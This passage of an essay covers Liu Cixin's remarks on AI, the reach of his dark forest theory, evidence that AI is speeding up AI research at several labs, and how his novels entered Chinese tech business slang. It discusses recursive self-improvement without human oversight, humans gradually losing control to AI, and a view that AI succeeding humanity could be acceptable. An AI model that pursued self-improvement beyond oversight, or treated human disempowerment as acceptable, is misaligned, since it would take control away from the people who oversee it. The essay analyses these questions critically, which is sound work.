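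Alignment research starts from that condition. People may be unable to correct the machine once it surpasses them, so they need to get its aims right beforehand. In principle they can, because the machine does not exist until they build it, and they can also decide not to build it. Liu's hunters have neither option because their neighbours already exist. The Chinese writer Zhang Xiaoyu has even used the technological explosion to argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to spare humans.

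The Chinese terms for technological explosion (技术爆炸) and intelligence explosion (智能爆炸) share the word 爆炸, "explosion." *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese venture investor 纪源资本 (GGV Capital), uses 技术爆炸 for the danger between civilizations in the novels and 智能爆炸 for AI that designs its successors. The distinction is easy to lose, though, and the same commentary suggests that the dark forest rule nearly sums up the standoff that could follow if AI developed beyond what humans can imagine.

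### What Liu says about self-improving AI

The commentary is also a second-hand account of Liu's late 2026 interview with Shi Pin Dao (食贫道), an independent online channel. Liu described three routes to AI. One trains systems on huge amounts of data and has produced today's large models. Another, symbolic AI, gives a machine facts and rules from which it derives conclusions, as in the syllogism about Socrates being mortal. The third, evolutionary AI, generates many candidate solutions, makes them compete and varies the winners.

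Liu had expected one of the other two routes to succeed before the data-driven one. He now worries that a breakthrough in either could combine with large models and produce a bigger jump in intelligence than people expect. 纪源资本 suggests how such combinations might work. A large model could propose an approach to a problem and a logical or mathematical solver could check it, or the model could write a batch of programs and a test could remove the slowest.

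This kind of jump would not need Good's loop, because human researchers could make the breakthrough and combine the parts themselves. It is closer to the technological explosion in Liu's novels, where an unforeseen discovery overturns a judgment about who is ahead. But Liu also raises Good's possibility. According to the commentary, he thinks people should watch for AI that helps create the next generation of AI, since intelligence could then improve in rapid cycles.

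The commentary adds that humans can supply only so much computing power, so after a certain number of cycles an AI might be unable to get what it needs. In that case, humanity would have been protected by its own limitations. It is unclear from the wording whether this is Liu's view or the investor's.

Liu's doubts about the singularity are better sourced, because they come from a published Q&A. In People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026), he describes the singularity as the point at which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence and changes society, politics and the economy in unimaginable ways. He then says this "may be an oversimplification". Even if AI advances that fast, he says, humanity has "many cards to play". He thinks it more likely that brain-computer interfaces and similar technologies will advance too, so that humans and AI increasingly merge.

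Liu objects to the assumption that humans would stay as they are while AI improved, not to the idea that AI could improve very quickly. The longer Chinese text, 陈's *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (2026), supports this reading. In it, Liu says that if AI passed the singularity while humans remained at their current level, AI would itself have become an "alien", and humans would first have to deal with what that meant for their survival. His solution is merging, but it would have to happen about as fast as AI improves, and he gives no reason to expect that it will.

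### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so part of Good's loop already exists. The open questions are how much this speeds up progress and whether each speed-up will lead to another.

Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem at first to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It said some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, said in late November that recursive self-improvement was contributing a great deal to its progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

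Much depends on what recursive self-improvement means. The News International explains it as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. A lab can get a lot of this help without making much faster progress overall if other steps hold it up. 羅's *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that Kavukcuoglu does not expect Google to remove human oversight entirely. A month and a half of further progress might also explain part of the difference.

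The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, where the evaluation group METR had unusually deep access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

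If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends partly on computing power and partly on better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour.

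Cotra puts the current figure closer to ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, but she calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for the doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's rate also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced such models, and nobody credited AI agents with that because they were not yet good enough. METR's researchers saw evidence that outsiders have not, so their explanation deserves some weight, but the public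 trend fits both explanations.

OpenAI's data raise a similar question. In November, its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

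The test sample was small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. So although loss improved slowly before 2026, the models' capabilities could still have improved quickly.

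Even if the bend in the curve is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

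Whether a speed-up turns into an explosion depends partly on computing power, the brake in the 纪源资本 commentary. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Computing power could block the second step, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Davidson argues that a doubling of progress through extra labour rules out the strongest versions of this objection. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and some methods may only work, or only be discoverable, in larger training runs. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

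Pachocki expects that AI may help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. He has proposed that each lab set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a given milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Lorica reports two of Anthropic's concerns. Labs might push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or they might spend the wait finding better ways to train. Better training methods could then let a lab make a large jump as soon as it was free to cross the limit, much as gw thinks OpenAI did after its two-year delay.

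## What does Liu Cixin himself say about AI and about his own theory?

Liu expects AI to take over most human work and much human decision-making, and he doubts that people could take them back. He also says that he loves AI, and that a future that does not belong to humans could still be meaningful. He says readers have applied the dark forest theory to areas he never meant it to cover. Nearly all of these remarks come from interviews and panel discussions that reporters edited and often translated, so small changes in wording from year to year may mean nothing.

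### From a borrowed speech to a rival author

Liu treated superhuman AI as a possible crisis before chatbots became popular. NewPages' *At Chinese Literature Today* excerpts an interview from the COVID-19 pandemic in which he says history can change direction at any moment. He gives a breakthrough that makes AI smarter than humans as an example of a crisis to prepare for.

In 2023 Liu used ChatGPT to help write a public speech because he was running out of time. He talked about it on 31 May in a livestream with Michael Yu Minhong, founder of the education company New Oriental. According to Qu's *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT*, the experience strengthened his belief that such programs could replace some human work. He also said that ChatGPT's influence would not lead to AI ruling over humans, as happens in science fiction. He was judging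 one chatbot in its first year, and he has since said much more drastic things about the systems that may follow it.

Global Times' *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity’s future with AI* (2024) reports that by the spring of 2024 Liu expected AI to replace human work in many fields in the short term. In the long term, he thought, its intelligence might approach or surpass that of humans, deeply affecting how people live, organize their societies and understand the world. He hoped to write about this, but thought AI might replace him first. He still called himself a firm optimist about humanity's future, provided that people keep exploring and don't settle for a comfortable life on Earth.

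He sounded more enthusiastic on 13 October 2024, at the opening of a week of science fiction events in Yangquan, the city in Shanxi where he grew up. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had just won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI model that predicts the structure of proteins. Liu said scientists might once have needed years for a single protein, while AI could do nine in a second. Yang and Zhu (2024) report in *Sci-fi author finds productive forces a 'shocking leap'* that the change in how people do science mattered most to him. He also mentioned the driverless taxis that were worrying cab drivers in Wuhan, and compared the moment with the early nineteenth century, when organized British workers known as the Luddites destroyed the textile machines that were displacing them. He said people could begin a new era if they made the right choices.

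Liu's forecasts about his own profession have been fairly steady. In December 2024, he told a Beijing forum by video that AI might write well within five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025). Three months later, when an interviewer at the China Science Fiction Convention asked whether the Chinese AI system DeepSeek could replace science fiction writers, he thought it unlikely for now but possible in theory within ten or twenty years. He imagined readers describing the novel they wanted and asking for another version if they didn't like the first.

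His explanation had changed. He used to agree that such systems only recombine existing data and lack emotion and experience of life. By March 2025, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025), he had decided that the gap between human and machine cognition was smaller than people think. He said writers "should stop comforting ourselves". A year later he made the same complaint about a belief many people in technology hold about humanity as a whole.

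In between, his remarks grew warmer. On 18 October 2025, the day the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave him an honorary doctorate, he told its staff and students that humans have built-in limits of mind and body, and that AI might get past those limits and spread human civilization across the cosmos (HKUST, 2025). In December 2025 he told the South China Morning Post that he would be happy if AI surpassed humans. He could be happy about that and still want humans to stay in charge.

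### "A road with no return"

Liu gave his most detailed account of losing control on 28 March 2026, at a forum during the China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing. The other speakers were Mi Lei, a founding partner of the technology investor CAS Star; Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360; and Zhang Shuangnan, an astrophysicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. 米, 刘 and colleagues (2026) published an edited transcript as *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The gravity of reality and the boundaries of imagination").

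Mi first asked whether humans evolve or degenerate when they outsource their thinking to AI, and whether AI will eventually make them obsolete. Liu answered that AI might start by taking over repetitive, fairly unimportant tasks and the small amount of power that goes with them. It would then move into more important decisions, and eventually take over a large part, perhaps most, of the work, the decisions and the running of society.

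He called this a road with no return. If people hand a complicated social function to AI and later want it back, the AI might well return it. But by then people may not want the job, and they would no longer be able to do it if they took it on.

Liu said that Mi's question about evolution or degeneration would therefore stop mattering. People might still be enterprising, inventive and eager to explore, but those qualities would be of little use in a world they did not control. "The subject of civilization", meaning whoever acts and decides on its behalf, would have changed.

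In Liu's example, humans lose control to an AI that isn't hostile and gives power back when they ask. They lose control because relying on the AI is convenient and they lose the skills to do without it. AI safety researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. Making an AI obedient would not prevent it, because the AI does what people want at every step.

As an example, Zhou described learning to program with AI agents, which wrote code faster than he could read it. He was soon managing several at once and could not keep up. He expects people to delegate some of the writing first, then reviewing and maintenance, until they have handed over everything without noticing and can no longer program. Zhang Shuangnan, who had also gone back to programming with AI, asked where future experts would come from if nobody did the basic work that experts learn from.

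Zhang was otherwise the most hopeful of the four. He said that machines have always made up for human weaknesses, first in strength and speed and now in memory and reasoning, and that people will deal with a threat once they recognize it. His confidence seems best founded where a lapse in skill is easy to notice and cheap to prevent. Pilots, for example, can practise flying by hand even though the autopilot usually does it. It is harder to see who would pay for a whole society to keep practising work that AI does better, especially if competitors had stopped paying for it. But Liu gives no reason why this would be impossible, so the road he describes may be hard to leave but not strictly one-way.

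Liu saw no good option on jobs except to adapt. He thought only a minority would have work, so societies might have to change their most basic rule of distribution, that those who do not work shall not eat. He described two possible outcomes. In one, people fail to sort out their relationship with AI and go through unrest like that of the Luddites. In the other, they rebuild their economic and political institutions, and most of them live in comfort that technology provides. He found it hard to imagine what would become of human culture in the second case, and said it was difficult to judge which outcome was good and which was dangerous.

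### Merging as a consolation

Mi answered that humans and AI would evolve together. He argued that carbon-based life has too many defects to face the universe alone, so humanity's descendants would be a blend of carbon and silicon. Liu replied that this might be something humans tell themselves for comfort.

Liu borrowed an image of AI as an express train that doesn't stop at stations. People tend to imagine that when AI catches up with human intelligence, the two will run side by side for a while and humans can climb aboard. Liu thought the train might pass in an instant and then pull away ever faster. Human intelligence would soon be so far behind that blending a little of it into the AI would hardly matter to civilization as a whole.

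Liu was asking only what humans would contribute to civilization after merging with AI, and his answer was very little. Someone might still want to merge for personal reasons, such as living longer or understanding more of what was going on. His argument also depends on when the merger happens. If people could merge with AI gradually, while the two were still close in ability, AI would never leave them behind.

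Mi suggested linking human brains to one another and to AI computing centres through brain-computer interfaces, but Liu gave a reason to doubt that too. He said today's interfaces read patterns of brain activity and translate them into commands. Sending memories or conscious thoughts from one brain to another is a different kind of task, and researchers know very little about how the brain forms a memory, let alone how it produces consciousness. He thought that such links might be possible one day but that the technology was far behind AI.

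### "A strong affection for AI"

A little over six months later, Liu sounded much more cheerful. He spoke to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on the sidelines of the Galaxy Awards for science fiction in Zigong, in an interview published on 10 October 2026 (Chen, 2026, *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*). He said most people worry about whether AI will replace or conquer humanity, but his own attitude was "somewhat unconventional" because he loves AI. The newspaper's English edition translates this love as "a strong affection".

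His reason is that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and, with their present abilities, will never spread from Earth into the universe. He thinks AI could overcome those limits, so humanity's greatest ambitions may ultimately depend on it. The English edition weakens this claim slightly by calling AI a "catalyst". He added that AI shows where civilization on Earth is heading, and that this future "may not belong to humans, but it will still be meaningful."

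In Hong Kong a year earlier, he had spoken of AI spreading *human* civilization. This time he spoke of the civilization of Earth, whose future might not belong to humans. That goes further than his earlier remark, though two reported remarks are limited evidence of what he thinks.

Liu still sees roles for people. In the Chinese text by 陈, he says the humanities may become more important as AI takes over technical work, because only they can answer what makes human life worth living in a society where people no longer have to work. He also wants crewed missions to Mars, the asteroid belt and the moons of Jupiter. Robots could explore those places, but he thinks humans reaching them has a meaning of its own.

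When the interviewer asked about the singularity, Liu said that humans still have many options and are more likely to merge with AI than to be left behind by it.

### Do the two accounts fit together?

Liu's March and October remarks are mostly consistent, because in March he was mainly predicting what would happen and in October he was mainly judging whether it would be worthwhile. Someone can expect humans to lose control and also think that what follows has value. Both times, Liu accepted that something other than humanity may end up with the leading role.

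His hopes for space connect the two. In March, Zhang Shuangnan asked Liu whether he still believed that humanity's future lay among the stars. Liu said yes, and cited H. G. Wells for the idea that humans will either fill the universe or die out. He said that even a pleasant future would be bleak without travel between the stars. By that standard, if humans cannot make the journey, an AI that can is a reason for hope even if people have lost control of it.

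His remarks about merging are less consistent. In March he called it a consolation that would probably add little, and said brain-computer interfaces were far behind AI. In October he said merging was the more likely course and that the interfaces were advancing rapidly. He may have had different stages in mind, since the March argument concerns an AI that has already passed humans and the October answer concerns people who merge with it before that point. But he used the image of the train to show that there might be no such intermediate period. He did not say in October what, if anything, had changed his mind.

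The road with no return is also in tension with the "many cards to play". They could both be true if humans hold the cards now and lose them later. But Liu describes people handing over power willingly and gradually, so it isn't clear when they would decide to use them.

The setting may explain why Liu sounded more optimistic in an interview with an official newspaper than in a debate among technologists. It can't explain his affection for AI, which he had already expressed in similar terms in Hong Kong and repeated late in 2026 to the independent channel Shi Pin Dao. According to 纪源资本, he told the channel that the human body is limited and that AI may one day go out into the universe on humanity's behalf. The first social effect he mentioned was unemployment. His statements on merging conflict, but he gave more argument for the one he made in March.

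### Hoping for a successor

Liu's October remarks are a mild version of what can be called the succession view, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to carry on civilization in humanity's place. He says that a future that may not belong to humans would be meaningful, but he does not say that it would be better than a human one or that anyone should hasten it.

Someone alarmed about AI and someone who holds the succession view may agree on how likely humans are to lose control, but disagree about whether that would be a disaster. Liu still cares a great deal about what comes after humanity. He wants it to reach the stars and would count it as a failure if it stayed at home.

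Liu's remarks of March and October can be combined into an argument for succession. A civilization that never leaves its planet will eventually die there. Humans, as they are, cannot spread through the universe, but AI may be able to. So if Earth's civilization has a long future, AI will probably carry it on.

The second step is open to doubt, and Liu's wish for crewed voyages to Jupiter's moons suggests that he hasn't given up on people going at least part of the way. Humans could also use AI to design better ships or to change their own bodies. AI would then help spread human civilization rather than replace it.

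A bigger gap is that Liu never says what an AI would have to inherit for its future to count as meaningful. A machine might fill the galaxy with copies of itself while caring about nothing people have ever valued, and perhaps without experiencing anything. Few people would regard this as the continuation of Earth's civilization. Anyone who hopes for a worthy successor therefore has a strong interest in alignment. Liu's remarks about the humanities come close to this question, but they concern how people should live, not what AI should value.

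He also doesn't say what would happen to the people alive at the time. The humans in his March scenario are comfortable and idle, which suggests that he imagines them surviving but no longer being important. People who object to succession are often worried that humans would be killed, and his reasons for optimism don't address that.

### What he says about the dark forest

Liu stated the scope of his theory most clearly in a December 2017 interview for China Daily, *A message from author* (Blair, 2017): "The dark forest applies to beings on different stars, not between humans." He said his readers' biggest misunderstanding of the book was believing that the theory applies between humans.

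His two reasons were that people on Earth belong to one species, which makes it easier for them to understand each other, and that they are in contact, so they can talk about what they don't understand. Civilizations on different stars have no such opportunity. He said that rising powers have often come into conflict with established ones but that war is not always the only solution, and he did not expect a massive international war. An AI doesn't fit neatly into either of his cases, because it can talk with people but does not belong to their species.

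Liu regarded the dark forest as only one of many possibilities, even between the stars. That is a much weaker claim than Luo Ji's, and it agrees better with the models in the second section, where the outcome changes with how often strikes succeed and how much the attacker loses by making them. In remarks from the 2026 convention that appear in 科技日报's *中国科幻产业的未来赛道在哪儿* (2026), he calls science fiction a thought experiment that a civilization needs to carry out before it sets off into the universe. His weaker claim fits that view, because a thought experiment can show what follows from its assumptions without showing that they are true.

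In the October 2026 interview, Liu went further and expressed something like regret. He said that if he could go back twenty years, he would hesitate before putting some of the dark material into the novels. He had used it to hook readers, and people now took it for a real law of cosmic sociology. Because he had so many readers, he felt that he had "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control". The complaint is plainer in Chinese. In the English edition, people interpret the dark themes as reflections of "cosmic sociology", with no mention that they mistake a fictional law for a real one.

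Liu did not mention the dark forest by name, but no other law of cosmic sociology seems to fit his remark. The remark undermines any appeal to him as an authority warning that the world really works this way. His regret does not refute the theory, because an argument invented to grip readers may still be sound, so objections to it need support of their own.

He has not given up the fear behind the theory either. In a speech reported in *Liu Cixin dissects the popularity of his epic work* (Yang, 2025), he argued that extraterrestrial civilizations pose a real threat and that their possible arrival is humanity's greatest uncertainty. When the People's Daily interviewer brought up new guidelines from the International Academy of Astronautics, which tell people not to answer alien signals on their own initiative, he thought the caution was common sense and compared it to parents teaching children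 not to open the door to strangers. But he doubted that anyone could enforce the rule, since a private reply would be hard to detect. His position is thus close to the defensible half of the theory, which is about keeping quiet. In the same interview, he said that if he could witness one moment in the universe, he would choose the appearance of another intelligent civilization that humans could communicate with.

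### AI in his fiction

Liu has written surprisingly little about AI, given how often his ideas turn up in discussions of it. 纪源资本 observes that AI is neither a main nor a supporting character in his earlier novels. That is a slight exaggeration, since the envoy Sophon in *Death's End* is a humanlike robot that the sophons control. But she speaks for the Trisolarans, and the story is about their intentions, not hers.

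The investor's explanation is that Liu was interested in what any technological breakthrough does to a civilization, whether it is a material, a weapon or a way to alter space, rather than in AI specifically. The plot also left little room for AI. The Trisolarans are already a superior intelligence that people struggle to understand, and a human-built one might have taken over the Wallfacers' job of outwitting them. And Liu finished the trilogy in 2010, before the current wave of AI began.

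His early novel *China 2185* comes much closer to the subject. He wrote it in 1989, and it circulated online. A young engineer scans the brains of several dead people, including Mao Zedong, and brings them back as minds inside a computer network. One of them, an ordinary old man, copies himself repeatedly and founds a digital republic. Its citizens think so fast that centuries pass for them within hours, and the government ends the republic by cutting off the power. In March 2026, by contrast, Liu described a society that would no longer want to switch off its AI and could not manage on its own if it did.

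At the March forum, Mi asked how Liu would work powerful AI into *The Three-Body Problem*. Liu said the best example of science fiction and AI in his work was a different story, his 2000 novella *The Wandering Earth*. In it, the Sun is about to destroy the inner planets, and people choose to fit the Earth with giant engines and push it to another star rather than flee in spaceships. If he were writing it today, he said, a more obvious choice would be to upload everyone to a server. Humanity would then fit into a very small machine and be far more likely to survive.

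This solution assumes that people could copy a mind completely, which is even harder than the brain-to-brain links he thought were out of reach for now. It would also let humans become digital themselves instead of handing civilization over to a separate AI, so it offers a more hopeful view of their place in the future than his argument about the train does.

Liu told Shi Pin Dao he would give AI more space if he were writing science fiction now. He has never used AI to write fiction. At the forum, he said his generation of authors may keep an honour that nobody can have again, the certainty that a human wrote their books, whether good or bad.

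## How did the novels enter Chinese tech culture?

Chinese internet founders took up the trilogy in the early 2010s, mainly to talk about competition between companies. Terms from the novels became business slang, and several AI and computing projects now have names that also appear in the books. There is far less evidence that they influence what AI companies build.

### From student readers to company founders

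The Chinese market for science fiction was small when Liu began the trilogy. According to the media commentator Wei Wuhui (魏武挥, 2015), such books usually sold only a few thousand copies. Liu (2014) recalled in *The Worst of All Possible Universes and the Best of All Possible Earths*, an essay for American readers, that the main buyers were high school and college students.

*A Space for Resistance and Reinvention* (Shuwen Yang, 2021), a master's thesis on Chinese science fiction fans, quotes a March 2010 interview in which Liu compared the trilogy to an American television drama, where each new season depends on how the market receives the last. *The Dark Forest* had sold tens of thousands of copies by then, enough for him to continue the trilogy. Many of his fans met on internet forums, so the books had an audience close to the internet industry from early on.

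Liu and his publisher expected the third volume, *Death's End*, to sell badly because it is set in the far future and far from Earth, and they believed neither interested Chinese readers. Liu gave up on attracting new readers and wrote it for himself and other committed fans. To his surprise, it made the whole series popular. Kun's profile, from about 2011, puts sales of the trilogy at 300,000 copies, but Liu still denied being famous, pointing out that he was not on state television or the home page of Sina, one of China's big web portals.

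In Liu's account, IT entrepreneurs were the next to notice the novels. They debated the dark forest and the attack that flattens the Solar System as metaphors for the cutthroat competition among China's web companies. Literary critics, who had ignored science fiction for decades, came after them. Wei gives the founders more credit, calling them the trilogy's tipping point because people throughout the industry copied their enthusiasm. He offers no sales figures to support this, and the books already had a large readership. But founders could recommend them to people who would never have picked up a science fiction magazine.

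Public praise from several of the best-known founders is on record by 2015:

- Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, had posted about the novel on the microblogging service Weibo by August 2014. *黑暗森林搜索版* (2014) ("The dark forest, search edition"), an article on the news site Huanqiu, joked that the comments under his posts were at last about something other than failing to get hold of a Xiaomi phone.
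- Pony Ma, who runs Tencent, named *Three Body* and Liu's latest short stories when an interviewer at a University of Hong Kong forum in mid-2015 asked what he was reading.
- Zhou Hongyi of 360 was enough of a fan to get a small part in a film adaptation, as an expert in a military think tank.
- Liu Chuanzhi, the founder of Lenovo, and Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, had each spoken of liking the books.

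Wei is the source for all but the first of these, and says the founders love the trilogy, at least on the surface. Ma's answer shows that he was reading Liu, but not that he drew any lesson for Tencent.

Among the founders, Lei has the best-documented view of how the books are useful. In an interview on 30 November 2019, at the tenth-anniversary conference of the venture capital firm 晨兴资本 (Morningside), he compared the dark forest with the business world. According to Yang's summary, he argued that its theories work as strategies in the IT industry.

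A stronger story about Lei is hearsay. The science fiction scholar Wu Yan told Blair (2018), in *Is the earth a 'Dark Forest'?*, that Lei believed the trilogy had given him secret ideas about how to compete. Wu said he had also heard that Xiaomi told all its staff to study the book as a guide to the market, and that 360, Tencent and Baidu were paying attention to it.

### What founders recognised in the books

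Wei argues that the novels appealed to founders because they described conditions founders already knew. Two or three giants usually divided up each part of the internet market, so a company that fell behind might not survive. Luo Ji's technological explosion also had parallels in the industry. AOL and Yahoo had quickly lost their lead to Google, and Facebook was now threatening Google. In China, Baidu had overtaken the early web portals and was for a time the country's most valuable internet company, but by 2015 its market value was less than half that of either Alibaba or Tencent.

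Wei also notes that internet businesses can grow exponentially. A company that keeps doubling looks harmless for a long time, and by the time a larger rival takes it seriously, it may be too late to stop it. Luo Ji fears weak neighbours for a similar reason.

Chinese internet companies were fighting each other before they adopted the dark forest as a metaphor. 360 and Tencent were in a bitter public dispute in the autumn of 2010, before the last volume of the trilogy came out. Wei also recalls that China's early internet companies admired martial-arts novels, in which the strongest fighter makes the rules. Founders therefore probably chose stories that matched a view of business they already held. Liu gave them a more scientific-sounding version of that view, in which ruthlessness follows from logic.

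### Dimensional-reduction strikes

The most successful borrowing is 降维打击, a "dimensional-reduction strike". It comes from the attack in *Death's End* that flattens the Solar System into two dimensions. In business, the phrase describes a company that competes at a level its rival cannot match.

Wei's example is competition between apps people use often and apps they use rarely, with frequency of use as the extra dimension. Suppose people open a messaging app thirty times a day and a taxi app twice a week. If the messaging company adds a button for calling taxis, it can put its service in front of customers constantly and at almost no cost. The taxi company may have the better service, but it has no comparable way to reach them.

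The expression soon spread beyond conversation. Yang reports that several books of business case studies have it in their titles.

People who use "dimensional-reduction strike" as slang usually mean an attack that is much safer for the attacker than the one in the novel. There, the collapse keeps spreading beyond the target, so a civilization that uses such weapons must prepare to live in two dimensions itself. A closer business equivalent would be a price war that ruins a whole industry, including the company that started it.

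### A search war in the dark forest

The Huanqiu article applies the dark forest to the competition between Baidu and Shenma, a small mobile search engine. UC, the maker of a popular phone browser, launched Shenma in April 2014 by redirecting some of the browser's searches that had previously gone to Baidu. The article divides the story into three periods named after eras in the novels.

The first is the "deterrence era", from 2009 to 2012. Baidu was far larger than UC, but at one point reportedly got 70 per cent of its mobile traffic through UC's browser. UC relied on Baidu for money and resources. Each could hurt the other, and at first they also had a common enemy in Google. Baidu therefore did nothing about UC's work on search, which according to UC had started in 2010.

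The "broadcast era" began in August 2012, when Zhou's company, 360, used its desktop browser to attack Baidu. 360 took 10 per cent of the desktop search market overnight and later more than 20 per cent. The article compares this to broadcasting Baidu's coordinates, because it drew everyone's attention to Baidu's lack of a strong mobile product through which people would reach its search engine. Baidu offered 2 billion dollars for UC but was unsuccessful, and it spent 1.9 billion on another company, 91.

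In the "bunker era", which began in April 2014, Shenma sheltered behind UC's browser as the humans in *Death's End* shelter behind the outer planets. It had about 130 million monthly users. Baidu was worth more than 70 billion dollars and UC about 4 billion, so the article concluded that Shenma could win only through a technological explosion in mobile search. The article also defended Baidu's efforts to crush Shenma, arguing that the matter was one of survival rather than morality and that exterminating a competitor was the highest form of taking it seriously.

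The comparison makes a complicated business story easy to follow, but it fits only in places. A sudden leap by a small company was a danger to Baidu, but most of the other conditions behind the dark forest were absent. The two companies could talk whenever they liked, and Baidu even tried to buy UC. Courts and regulators could punish some kinds of attack. Their "deterrence" also differed from Luo Ji's, which works because an unknown third party would destroy both sides. Baidu and UC instead had a reason to form an ordinary alliance against Google, a stronger rival.

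Businesses also have trouble following the rule about hiding. Wei quotes a popular summary of the dark forest, sixteen characters long in Chinese, which advises disguising and protecting oneself, then finding and killing the target. A startup can keep a product secret before launch, but afterwards it has to advertise, and its competitors see the advertisements too. So the business version keeps the rule about striking first and has little use for the more defensible rule about hiding.

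Liu has never endorsed this reading. In his 2014 essay, he described the entrepreneurs' metaphors as one of the surprising things that had happened to his book. He told The World of Chinese's *Liu Cixin, China’s Sci-fi Master* (2015) that the theory was "not for the people of Earth". Two years later he said much the same to Blair, adding that the content of the book is not a metaphor for reality and that reading it as one would make its logic absurd. The New Yorker's *Liu Cixin’s War of the Worlds* (2019) reported that entrepreneurs were still using the trilogy to describe corporate competition.

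### Two favourite quotations

The first of the much-quoted lines is that weakness and ignorance are no barrier to survival, but arrogance is. The Huanqiu article uses it to explain why Baidu had to respond so strongly to Shenma, a competitor with a much smaller market share. It argues that Baidu had twice missed a chance to destroy Shenma before it became dangerous, and could not risk being complacent again.

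This is sensible advice for a market leader, and it doesn't depend on the novels. It is less reliable as encouragement for small companies. In the novels, weak civilizations usually die however humble they are, and most startups fail for reasons other than arrogance.

The other line comes from Thomas Wade, the intelligence chief whom the Trisolarans judged certain to carry out a threat. In *Death's End*, he is in an armed standoff with the government over research into light-speed ships when Cheng Xin orders him to surrender. He tells her that if people lose their human nature they lose a great deal, but if they lose their bestial nature they lose everything. She chooses human nature, and he obeys her. When the Solar System collapses, almost nobody has a ship fast enough to escape.

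Outside the story, Wade's line becomes a slogan for ruthless management. The Huanqiu article doesn't quote him, but it similarly treats destroying a competitor as the first law of survival. Wei finds the same attitude in another line from the third novel, which he gives as "毁灭你,与你何干?" (roughly, "I'm destroying you; what business is it of yours?"). He jokes that this is how internet bosses feel in private, but he doesn't report any of them saying it.

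Wade's argument is also weaker outside the novel. He is talking about human survival, where one mistake can be final, whereas a company that loses a market can try another, and its staff can find other jobs.

### Wallfacers, sophons and satellites

The same vocabulary later appeared more visibly in the names of Chinese AI companies, though the link to the novels is clearer for some names than for others.

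ModelBest, a Beijing company that makes AI models small enough to run on phones, has the Chinese name 面壁智能. The last two characters mean "intelligence", and the first two begin 面壁者, Liu's word for a Wallfacer. But 面壁, "facing the wall", is much older than the trilogy. It traditionally describes the nine years that the Buddhist monk Bodhidharma is said to have spent meditating in front of a cave wall, and by extension any long period of concentrated study. Either meaning would suit a research company, and the founders may have intended both. The comparison with the novel is inexact, because Wallfacers work in secret and ModelBest has released many of its models for anyone to download.

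The reference is clearer in 智子引擎, or Sophon Engine, a startup that develops models that work with text, images and video. 智子, the novels' term for a sophon, is a pun that joins 智, "intelligence", to the ending of 质子, "proton". A supercomputer inside a proton is an attractive emblem for an AI company, though sophons in the novels are used for spying and sabotage.

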